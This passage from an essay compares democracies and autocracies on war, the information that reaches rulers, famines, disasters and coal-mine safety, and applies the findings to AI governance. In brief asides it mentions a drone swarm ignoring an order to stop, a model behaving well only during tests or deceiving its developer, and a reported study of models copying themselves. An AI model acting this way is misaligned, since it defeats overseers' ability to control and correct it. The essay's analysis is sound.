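When Biddle and Long held only numbers and weapons constant, the more democratic side did better, as Reiter and Stam would expect. Biddle and Long then added three things that tend to go with democracy: education, peaceful relations between soldiers and civilian rulers, and culture. Their equation now explained 42% of the variation, up from 4%, and the effect of democracy reversed, so that among armies alike in these respects the more democratic one did worse.

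The reversal depends heavily on culture, which Biddle and Long measured only by each country's main religion. When they left culture out of the analysis, the reversal disappeared, and democracy made no significant difference in either direction. Most of the effect came from battles pitting the United States against Japan and North Korea, and Israel against its Arab enemies. Biddle and Long acknowledge that something other than culture may explain these results. The battle data are also rough. When they checked 33 entries against official histories, six were wrong by at least 20%.

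Biddle and Long call the question unresolved because democracy may have helped produce the better schools and more trustworthy generals that their analysis held constant.

*The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) offers a simpler explanation, that democracies win because they fight in larger and more powerful coalitions. Reiter and Stam found little support for a similar idea, and Desch and Choi, in *Democracy and Victory: Fair Fights or Food Fights?*, disagree about whether democratic allies are especially likely to win. If coalitions do explain the record, the closest parallel in AI is the group of American allies that helps keep advanced chips from China. Such a coalition could help democracies develop advanced AI first, but it wouldn't make any of them more careful.

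### Armies that rulers fear

Biddle and Long's finding on relations between soldiers and rulers is more robust than their finding on democracy. Armies from countries with more recent coups than their opponents did worse, whether or not the analysis controlled for culture. A ruler who fears a coup can purge officers, move commanders around, promote loyal officers over able ones, split the chain of command and stop units from talking to each other. These measures, which political scientists call coup-proofing, make a plot harder to organise but also make the army worse at fighting.

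Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) uses coup-proofing to explain why some autocracies fight much better than others. North Vietnam's leaders had little reason to fear their officers, and they promoted and trained them for battle. South Vietnam's rulers feared coups constantly, and much of their army fought poorly despite its American equipment. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, Saddam Hussein loosened his controls on part of the Iraqi army after years of costly failure, and those units then fought better.

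Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) attributes poor performance to ethnic inequality instead. Lyall scored armies in conventional wars since 1800 by how badly their states treated the soldiers' ethnic groups. More unequal armies had more desertion and defection, and lost more soldiers for each enemy soldier they killed. Democracies can have this weakness too. For example, the United States fought both world wars with segregated forces.

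Both books suggest that dividing states into democracies and autocracies is too coarse. An autocracy whose ruling party trusts its army can fight about as well as a democracy, while one led by a personalist ruler who trusts nobody may fight very badly.

Coup-proofing would be dangerous in an army that relied on AI. If targeting software began to mistake ambulances for troop carriers in one sector, soldiers in the next sector would need to know that day. But if the ruler had cut the links between units to prevent a coup, the warning would have to go through the capital, which would delay it. Autonomous weapons may also appeal most to a ruler who fears his officers, since drones can't join a coup. Such a ruler would probably put a few loyal people in control of the drones, whether or not they understood the software.

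### From careful wars to careful AI

The idea that democracies choose their wars carefully is the part of this debate most relevant to AI. A president who avoids wars he might lose might also avoid releasing an AI system that could go badly wrong, though the comparison has several weak points.

Voters can punish a leader for a lost war because they can see that it is lost. AI risks may stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a government allows a system with a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident. Over a four-year term, the chance of no accident is 92%. The government enjoys the economic benefits, and a successor may well be in office if an accident happens. An autocrat who expects to rule for 20 years faces a 33% chance of an accident while in power, so in this example he has more reason to worry about the risk.

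Leaders who choose carefully can still choose something dangerous. Reiter and Stam say that democratic leaders avoid wars they expect to lose but readily start ones they expect to win. American leaders who thought they could win an AI race might therefore enter it confidently, even if winning it were dangerous for everyone. A president might also approve a system that his own advisers considered unsafe, to avoid losing votes for appearing to let China pull ahead, much as Johnson escalated the Vietnam War when his officials expected it to end in stalemate.

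Good information about AI is also harder to get. Reiter concedes that elected leaders can decide badly when they know little about military affairs and rely uncritically on their generals, as he thinks Israel's leaders did before the 1982 Lebanon war. Most politicians know little about AI, and the people best able to advise them often work for companies that want to sell it.

Secrecy weakens the argument further. According to Reiter and Stam, democracies that act covertly behave more like other states, starting doomed ventures, using violence against other democracies and violating their opponents' human rights. Reiter calls secrecy a dilemma for the theory, because surprise is useful in war but open debate is supposed to keep democracies out of foolish wars. If that is correct, we should expect democracy to encourage caution least in secret military AI projects, which may also be among the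 most dangerous.

The evidence on fighting is even less useful, because success in battle isn't the same as safety. Biddle and Long's measure counts the soldiers lost on each side but not civilians. A drone swarm that destroyed an enemy division while its own side lost few soldiers would score highly, even if it then ignored the order to stop.

### Needing citizens

If Reiter and Stam are right, citizens of democracies fight with initiative because the state values them as individuals, and their leaders are careful because the citizens who bear the deaths in war can also vote. The advantage in initiative would matter less if AI did the fighting, because a drone built in a dictatorship can act as independently as one built in a democracy. AI could also reduce the value of an educated population, which Biddle and Long found useful in battle, because an army that can ask an AI how to repair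 an engine needs fewer trained mechanics. Democracies might lose little from these changes, since the evidence that their soldiers fight better is weak.

The effect on leaders could be more serious. Public support for a war falls as casualties mount, which is one reason democratic leaders avoid long wars. A government that could fight with machines would risk few of its voters' lives, so it would lose fewer votes over a bad war. Democracies might then choose their wars less carefully.

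*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed their taxes, work and military service. If AI supplied all of these, governments would have less reason to listen to the public, even without a coup or a rigged election. Citizens would still have some power through elections, but politicians would need little from them except votes. Whether this happens depends on how completely AI replaces people, and armies still need many people.

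### Military AI in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, and called for putting the newest AI models into military use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find out how a model behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it, which its developer may never have tested. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

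American forces have already used AI to find targets on a large scale. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI system from the American company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

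Those are press reports, and the Pentagon still hadn't released official findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

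If the press reports are right, the United States ignored warnings, so its institutions failed to prevent the strike. They did better at exposing it, since officials talked to reporters and the companies involved had to answer questions in public. But nearly nine months after the war began, the government had still not published its own account, so it is hard to know whether the main fault lay with the AI, the intelligence fed into it or the people who approved the target.

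Outsiders know much less about how China's armed forces use AI. Chinese strategists write of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up everything from reconnaissance to command. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has no comparable combat record with AI. Chinese officials would also be much less likely to tell a newspaper if one of their AI systems hit a school.

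The United States and its main rivals differ less over international rules. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

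China has officially been more open to a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned narrowly. In a 2018 position paper, it described them as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, able to evolve by themselves and impossible to switch off once launched. Almost any weapon an army would want to use falls outside that description, so a ban on those terms would constrain China very little.

Other governments have pushed for binding rules on autonomous weapons for years, including Austria, a democracy, and Pakistan, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. A state's position on such rules seems to depend more on whether it expects to lead in these weapons than on its regime type.

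## Does bad news reach the people in charge?

A government can't halt a dangerous AI project that it doesn't know about, and officials who fear for their careers tend to hide bad news. The more officials a warning has to pass through, the less likely it is to reach the top. If there are four officials between a project and the minister, and each passes on bad news 80% of the time, the minister hears about 41% of problems. If journalists independently expose 30% of all problems, that rises to 59%. Censorship removes this outside source and also weakens internal reporting, because officials have more reason to report a problem promptly when they think a newspaper may publish it.

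### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Wintrobe (1998) points out that a ruler can't use force or money to find out what people really think. The Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing, decided that only the Greeks really listened to music, because Greek cities kept sending him their prizes. Wintrobe saw this as a problem for every dictator, because the more people fear a ruler, the less they will say that might displease him. A ruler who gains power may therefore also have more reason to feel insecure.

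Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put the idea into a mathematical model and found that it holds only some of the time. In the model, a popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression. If everyone starts out thinking that the ruler is popular with probability p, the chance that a ruler who gets cheers really is popular is

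p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the public supports the ruler. In a mild regime, where a hostile public would still cheer 10% of the time, cheers raise that chance to 87%, and would-be rebels stay at home. Where a hostile public would cheer 80% of the time, cheers raise it only to 45%, so neither the ruler nor the opposition learns much. The ruler must then either call out the security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or do without them and risk overthrow. In a very repressive regime, calling them out has little downside for the ruler, who does it every time. A moderately repressive ruler may gamble that the cheers are real. Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian dictator, expected support from a Bucharest crowd in December 1989, but the crowd jeered, and he was executed within four days.

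Force can make up for ignorance about public opinion, because police can deter a crowd without knowing what it thinks. Force is much less useful against a faulty AI system. Unless a government shuts down every model in the country, it has to know which one is dangerous and why.

Autocrats also have ways of getting bad news. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov spent 15 years studying how communist governments gathered information, using several dozen archives and almost 100 interviews. In CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), he explains that officials distrusted polls showing 90% support but valued complaints. Complaints about matters such as housing stayed private, and their number showed how much people trusted the state to help. When complaints became rare, one Bulgarian official remarked that either the government had solved everyone's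 problems or people no longer trusted it. Dimitrov thinks the Eastern European regimes that fell in 1989 knew how unpopular they were but couldn't do anything about it.

Protests, like complaints, can inform leaders about local problems. *Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen 2013) argues that the Chinese government tolerates small protests over economic grievances because they show which groups are angry and which local officials are to blame. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) argues that investigative journalism about junior officials can inform the government in a similar way, and that the government can tighten restrictions on it when social tension rises.

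These substitutes work only in part. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, analysed leaked emails from the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture. They found 643 reports covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014, and could tell which complaints the department had sent up to the province. It was less likely to pass on accusations of embezzlement, graft or violence by the prefecture's own officials than complaints about schools or pollution. It also protected county governments whose leaders had worked with the prefecture's leaders or came from the same place. The staff left things out but seldom invented anything. Most of the complaints were on public websites, though, where provincial officials could have read them.

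For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied, and they were more likely to reply if the writer threatened to protest or to tell higher officials.

Leaders can learn about problems with schools and pollution from complaints because thousands of residents can see those problems. Very few people can see that a model behaves well only during tests, and most of them work for its developer, so a petition office would receive few if any complaints about it.

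### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Elected governments risk losing votes if they ignore starvation, and a free press tells them where it is happening. India's last great famine, in Bengal in 1943, took place under British rule and killed between two and three million people. Relief grew only after *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, published photographs of the dying. This case suggests that the press can have an effect even without democracy.

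Sen's main contrast was with China, where a famine between 1959 and 1961 killed 16.5 to 45 million people. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly transform farming and industry. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests that would please Mao, according to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). The central government therefore did not recognise the famine or organise relief until two years after it began. Officials' ambition also made the famine worse. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provincial leaders still hoping for full membership of the Party's Central Committee took more grain from farmers than those who already had it.

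Some bad news did reach Mao. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng, and the campaign intensified. Anyone else with doubts could see the risk of voicing them.

False reports were not the only cause of the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that villages kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that death rates were higher where people grew more food per head. They blame the state's rigid quotas, which were based on expected harvests and took a larger share from productive areas. Suppose two villages each need 35 tonnes of grain. The state demands 40 tonnes from one, which it expects to harvest 100, and 12 from the other, which it expects to harvest 70. If both harvests are 30% smaller than expected, the first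 village keeps 30 tonnes and goes hungry, while the second keeps 37 and has enough. Honest reports would have helped the first village only if someone could have changed its quota in time.

Sen's argument also applies less well to gradual harms, which matters for AI. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine did. The press reported on starving crowds but mostly not on chronic malnutrition. A free press would probably expose an AI system that shut down a power grid, but it might miss faults that built up slowly across thousands of companies.

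### Figures that outsiders can check

India and China differ in many ways besides regime type, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported economic growth with growth in night-time light recorded by satellites, which governments can't easily fake. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, even after Martinez allowed for differences in income and economic structure. The estimates imply that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

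In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez explains that autocracies mostly inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption. Their trade figures are more accurate, presumably because trading partners keep records too. If AI is similar, other countries should trust an autocracy's safety claims mainly where they can check them.

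But official figures can mislead the public without misleading the ruler. China's former premier Li Keqiang reportedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. Air pollution readings are a better test of what the central government knew, because it suspected local officials of tampering with them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of readings just before and after cities switched to automatic monitors. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles small enough to inhale, rose 35% immediately and stayed up.

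Beijing solved that problem with an instrument that was harder for local officials to manipulate. Instruments could also help with parts of AI safety, such as measuring how much computing power a laboratory uses. But no instrument yet measures how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so on that risk the government would still depend on what people were willing to report.

Democratic governments sometimes overstate growth too. Chan and co-authors, who also used night-time lights, found that over-reporting in democracies came before gains in popularity. Overstating growth by 1% was associated with a rise of about 0.5% in support for the incumbent.

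### SARS and COVID-19

The first known cases of SARS, a respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, and in early April the health minister still said it was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon in Beijing, knew of far more cases than the ministry admitted and wrote to journalists. *Time* magazine published his account. On 20 April the government sacked the minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339. SARS eventually killed 774 people around the world.

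China then built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, bypassing local officials. In late December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began seeing a strange pneumonia, local health officials kept hospitals from using the system as intended, according to later press investigations. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned colleagues in a private chat group on 30 December. Police made him sign a reprimand four days later, and in February he died of the disease. For nearly two weeks in January, the city announced no new cases while local politicians held their annual meetings.

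The central government was also slow to tell the public what it knew. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that national health officials privately warned of a possible pandemic on 14 January. The public learned on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and Wuhan went into lockdown on the 23rd. Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that acting a week earlier would have cut China's early cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. These are model estimates, but they suggest that the government's delay lost it much of the advantage of being able to lock down a city of 11 million people.

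Later in the pandemic, autocracies reported fewer COVID deaths per head than democracies, but their apparent advantage disappeared in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Some researchers had concluded from the reported deaths that autocracies handled the pandemic better. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared official COVID deaths with excess deaths using monthly data from 93 countries between March 2020 and December 2021. They controlled for infections, age, vaccination, income and government effectiveness, among other things. The gap between the two counts was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month, or about 6,350 more missing deaths a month in a country of 50 million.

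A gap between excess and reported deaths doesn't prove that a government lied, because excess deaths include people who died of other illnesses when hospitals were full. Neumayer and Plümper say that Belarus clearly fabricated its figures, but they can't show intent elsewhere. The link they found between regime type and the gap was weaker when they replaced V-Dem's index with the Polity score, and with Polity it was not statistically significant in a larger sample of 158 countries. Even with V-Dem's index, all the variables in their main equation together explained only about 18% of the variation in the gap. Regime type alone is therefore a poor guide to how honest a particular country's figures will be.

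Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) estimate in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis* that between 45% and 55% of the 134 governments they studied misreported COVID deaths in 2020 and 2021. Together these countries reported 5.08 million deaths when the true number was about 12.47 million. Weak record-keeping explains less than half of the misreporting. Misreporting was worse where governments faced fewer social and institutional constraints, and in countries with a communist past. But it was also worse in countries that held elections during the period. A government facing voters has more reason to hide deaths, even if courts and newspapers make hiding them harder.

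### When democracies misled themselves

The Vietnam War had no clear front line, so the US Army measured progress by counting enemy dead. Officers' careers came to depend on the count. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had served in the war. Of those who replied, 61% said that officers often inflated the count, and only 2% thought it was a valid measure of progress.

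A free press can expose bad news, but fear of coverage can also lead officials to suppress it. In 1967 the CIA analyst Sam Adams estimated that the enemy in Vietnam had up to 600,000 people under arms or in support. The US military command insisted on a figure below 300,000, partly because it feared that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher one, and the CIA gave way. A few months later, in the Tet Offensive, the enemy attacked more than 100 towns and cities.

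Reporters in Saigon contradicted official optimism from 1963. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history, showed that successive American governments had privately doubted their public claims. American troops stayed until 1973, so accurate reporting was available for about a decade before the policy fully changed.

The press and Congress were less sceptical about Iraq. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Specialists at the State Department and the Department of Energy disagreed with parts of the nuclear case, and the classified report recorded their objections. The public version left out much of the doubt. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

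In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction, told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had forced analysts to change their conclusions, but described a climate that discouraged scepticism. By then the war had lasted two years, and voters had re-elected the president who started it.

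Saddam Hussein was misinformed too. Woods, Lacey and Murray, who interviewed captured Iraqi leaders for an American military study, reported in 2006 that his subordinates had lied to him about his army's strength and the progress of weapons projects. Iraqis who knew the truth had no independent newspaper or parliament to tell, and outsiders learned of the lies only because the regime fell.

American institutions established the truth in both cases, and officials could say so without going to prison. But in Iraq the correction came ten months after an invasion that nobody could undo, and in Vietnam it took years to affect policy. Corrections that slow would probably come too late if people lost control of AI.

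### Who would report a dangerous model?

Whistleblower laws offer some protection, but an engineer in California who told a regulator or reporter that their company was about to release a dangerous model would probably still lose their job and perhaps some shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms within days of the news site Vox reporting them.

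An engineer in Hangzhou could report a problem to a manager, the company's Party committee or a government regulator. Going public if they did nothing would be far riskier. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lao criticised facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand state control. State media attacked Lao, and the authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. Censors have also removed articles that called for access to foreign AI tools or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work.

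An engineer in China would also find few allies. In the United States, unions, digital rights groups, parents and lawyers all put pressure on AI companies. Wang says the Chinese government has dismantled most of the independent organisations that could do the same. Like Drexel and Kelley, Wang thinks censorship helps explain why the Chinese public seems so enthusiastic about AI.

None of Wang's examples involves an engineer reporting a dangerous model, though. Censors mostly removed criticism of surveillance or of the state's plans for AI, while people could still discuss job losses and scams. Technical warnings may be even safer to publish. In December 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan, a state university in Shanghai, published a paper reporting that a model from Alibaba, a leading Chinese company, had copied itself in nine out of ten trials, and a Meta model in five out of ten. They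 called this a red line.

The Fudan researchers were academics testing a model that anyone could download. Someone inside a company who revealed a fault in an unreleased system would expose trade secrets and perhaps embarrass officials who had approved it. Jiang Yanyong's letter about SARS made him a hero for a time, but the authorities detained him the next year after he criticised the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Chinese engineers likewise can't be sure whether officials will accept a warning or punish it until they see the reaction.

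The difference between the two countries would be smaller for secret projects. An American who told a newspaper about a fault in a classified military system could face prison too. Congressional committees and inspectors general could still hear the complaint, but the public and other laboratories couldn't, so those laboratories wouldn't know to look for the same fault.

### When the ruler asks an AI

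A ruler who distrusts officials might ask an AI system instead. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, warns against this. In an autocracy, much of the data an AI system learns from comes from people who hide their opinions and officials who want to look good. The system may therefore repeat the ruler's assumptions and make them seem objective. The ruler then acts on them, and the results feed into the next round of data. Farrell and his co-authors expect autocrats to become more dangerous as they become more deluded. They think AI can also harm democracies, mainly by deepening bias and polarisation, but critics there can point out the errors in public.

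Accurate data doesn't solve another problem, which Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that looks for threats needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose it scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of both threats and innocent people. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold spares many of them but lets some threats through. They argue that officials in China tighten control until it causes a backlash and then loosen it abruptly, as with the COVID health codes on people's phones. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned angry bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

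Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove this dilemma, which is true in principle but may matter less in practice. If a second system could examine each of the 10,000 alarms closely and clear 99.9% of the innocent people, about ten of them would remain. Current models make that sort of checking much cheaper than it was when police did it by hand. The rarity of threats would then be less of an obstacle than the quality of the evidence.

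That evidence gives Anastasopoulos and Lian, like Farrell and his co-authors, their best argument. Local officials who need to show stability will underreport trouble, those who need to show vigilance will exaggerate it, and the software will turn both kinds of report into precise-looking scores. AI could still get around some officials. Most of the complaints that Pan and Chen studied were public, so a provincial governor could have used a capable model to read those without asking the prefecture, though not the complaints people were too frightened to post.

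A leader who used AI to oversee AI laboratories would be in a similar position. The AI might find faults that managers had left out of their reports if it had direct access to test results and computer logs, but with only the reports it would mostly repeat their contents. This is also true in a democracy, although a minister there who received a reassuring summary might still read about the fault in a newspaper.

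## Industrial accidents and natural disasters

A raw count of factory explosions would be very weak evidence about the effect of regime type on safety, because autocracies hide more of their accidents than democracies do and are poorer on average. Under-reporting lowers the count for autocracies and poverty raises it, both by unknown amounts.

Natural disasters allow a fairer test than industrial accidents, because no government decides how many earthquakes hit its country, and instruments abroad record them whether or not officials admit to them. Governments can still conceal deaths. China took three years to publish a death toll for the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, which killed about 242,000 people, and it treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets until 2005. If autocracies under-report deaths more than democracies do, a study that finds more deaths in autocracies probably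 understates the gap.

### Earthquakes, floods and storms

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but lost far fewer people. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies, and countries with better institutions generally, also lost fewer people.

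However, democracy, wealth and honest administration tend to go together, and their effects are hard to separate in a sample of 73 countries. Costa (2012) notes in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* that earlier researchers had linked fewer deaths to democracy, higher income, lower inequality and lower corruption. Persson and Povitkina argue in *Gimme Shelter* (2017) that democracy protects people from disasters only where public institutions work well.

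*Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, by Keefer, Neumayer and Plumper, studies earthquake deaths between 1960 and 2005. Earthquakes kill mainly by bringing down buildings, and governments can prevent many of those deaths by writing and enforcing building codes. Governments in earthquake zones have the most to gain from doing so, and a quake of a given strength does generally kill fewer people there. But governments respond less to the risk in poor countries, younger democracies, corrupt countries, and autocracies whose ruling parties are poorly institutionalised, meaning that they depend more on one leader than on rules that would outlast him.

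The difference between democracy and autocracy doesn't fully explain these results. Enforcing a building code costs money now and may not save any lives for 40 years, so a government needs a reason to care about the distant future. A ruling party that expects to be in power in 40 years has one, and so do parties in a long-established democracy. A dictator without a real party may not have one, and the same is true of a politician who doubts that a new democracy will last.

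Two earthquakes in early 2010 show how much building codes matter. The earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as the one in Haiti but killed around 525 people, compared with more than 100,000 in Haiti by most estimates. Haiti was far poorer, and its earthquake struck very close to the capital. But Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades, under both a dictatorship and elected governments.

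Elections can even discourage prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although it estimates that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. Turkey's government also wanted votes, although V-Dem counts the country as an electoral autocracy. In 2018, weeks before a general election, it let the owners of illegal buildings legalize them for a fee. Earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey in February 2023.

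### Chinese coal mines

There seems to be no equivalent study comparing factory or chemical accidents across regime types. The best evidence on industrial safety under an autocracy comes from within China, especially its coal mines.

China's coal mines used to have a terrible safety record. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, report that in 2001 the head of China's safety bureaucracy admitted that the death rate was 11 times Russia's and 15 times India's. In 2007 China mined 41% of the world's coal and at least 3,598 of its miners died, while the United States mined 19% and 34 died. China's death rate per tonne was about 48 times as high.

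India is the most interesting comparison because it was a democracy and no richer than China in 2001. But most Indian coal comes from open pits, which are much safer than the deep mines that supply most of China's, so geology explains some of the gap.

Jia and Nie avoid this problem by comparing China with itself. In their model, a mine can dig coal safely or bribe a local official to allow a cheaper method that sometimes kills people. The official loses his career only if there is an accident and the public or the central government finds out. For example, if the cheaper method has a 10% chance of a fatal accident each year, a cover-up works half the time, and the official's career is worth 5 million yuan to him, his expected loss is 250,000 yuan a year, so a larger bribe is worth taking. If every accident came to light, his expected loss would double to 500,000 yuan, and mines that couldn't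 afford the larger bribe would have to dig safely, so there would be fewer accidents.

A mine flood in Nandan County, in the southern region of Guangxi, fits the model well. It killed 81 miners in July 2001, and local officials helped the owner cover it up. When the news got out, it emerged that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes in the previous two years.

Jia and Nie studied deaths at large state-owned coal mines in 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005. The central government handed these mines to the provinces in March 1998 and took back safety supervision in February 2001. Deaths averaged about 2.5 per million tonnes, and provincial control raised the rate by about half that average. During provincial control, the rate was about twice as high where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province, presumably because a local had more contacts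 he could trust with a bribe. Having a native vice-governor made no difference before or after provincial control. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), supports both main findings.

The 2011 draft also found fewer deaths in provinces that published more newspapers, even though the state controlled them all. Jia and Nie called this result very preliminary, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared each vice-governor only with himself.

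These are failures of local officials whom the centre could not watch, the same information problem seen in SARS and the Great Leap Forward. In 2001 the centre responded by taking back supervision, and a democracy with corrupt local governments might well have done the same.

### Connections and death ceilings

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that workers at publicly listed Chinese companies whose executives had held senior government posts died in workplace accidents at two to three times the rate of workers at companies without such connections. Inspectors reported fewer major violations at the connected companies in years without a fatal accident, but as many as elsewhere in years with one. Connections therefore seem to have let companies skip safety measures but not escape blame after a fatal accident. The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces that made officials'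 promotions depend on safety targets.

Those targets were part of a national programme that began in 2004. The central government gave each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, and officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that totals just above the ceilings were reported far less often than totals just below them. Deaths depend partly on luck, so a province with a ceiling of 100 should be almost as likely to report 101 deaths as 99. If 99 is common and 101 is rare, someone is probably adjusting the figures.

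Fisman and Wang's suspicion of manipulation seems right, because accidents are too unpredictable for safety measures alone to produce such a sharp break. Safety measures could explain part of it, since a governor who has reached 98 deaths by November could save lives by closing the most dangerous mines until January. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines in accidental deaths in provinces that extended safety incentives to city officials. Some of the decline was probably real, although the incentives also gave officials more reason to hide deaths.

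An AI regulator could have the same problem. If it punished laboratories or officials for every reported incident above a set number, they would soon report totals just below that number.

### What happened to coal deaths

Deaths in Chinese coal accidents fell by far more than manipulation could explain. *Secret tunnels and unregistered workers*, a BBC report by Koh, cites Nie's tally that these accidents killed an average of 5,853 people a year between 1980 and 2010. In 2018 they killed 333, although output had more than doubled. Even if officials had hidden two of every three deaths in 2018 and none before, the total would still have fallen by 83%. In *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) also thinks it almost impossible that the official figures hide a lack of remarkable improvement.

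China's government closed thousands of small private mines, tightened the rules, introduced better gas monitoring and made it clearer who was to blame for accidents. Wright adds that economic development, changes in the labour market and the coal industry's economic health also helped. Miners who can find other work can refuse deadly jobs, and profitable mines can afford ventilation. It is hard to say how much the government's campaign achieved by itself.

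China's coal mines became safer quickly. American coal mining deaths peaked at more than 3,200 in 1907 and took about half a century to fall to the level that China reached in 2018, 16 years after its own peak. China could copy machines and methods that other countries had already developed. In 2018 it still had about five times as many deaths per tonne as the United States, down from 48 times as many.

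On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion in the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed 82 people. According to Dialogue Earth's *Deadly mine explosion in China linked to rising coal production*, it was China's deadliest coal accident since 2009, and reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin suggests that the company was illegally exceeding its production limits. The national regulator had listed the mine as disaster-prone in 2024 because of its high gas content (Fortune, 2026). Koh writes that the company received two penalties for safety violations in 2025.

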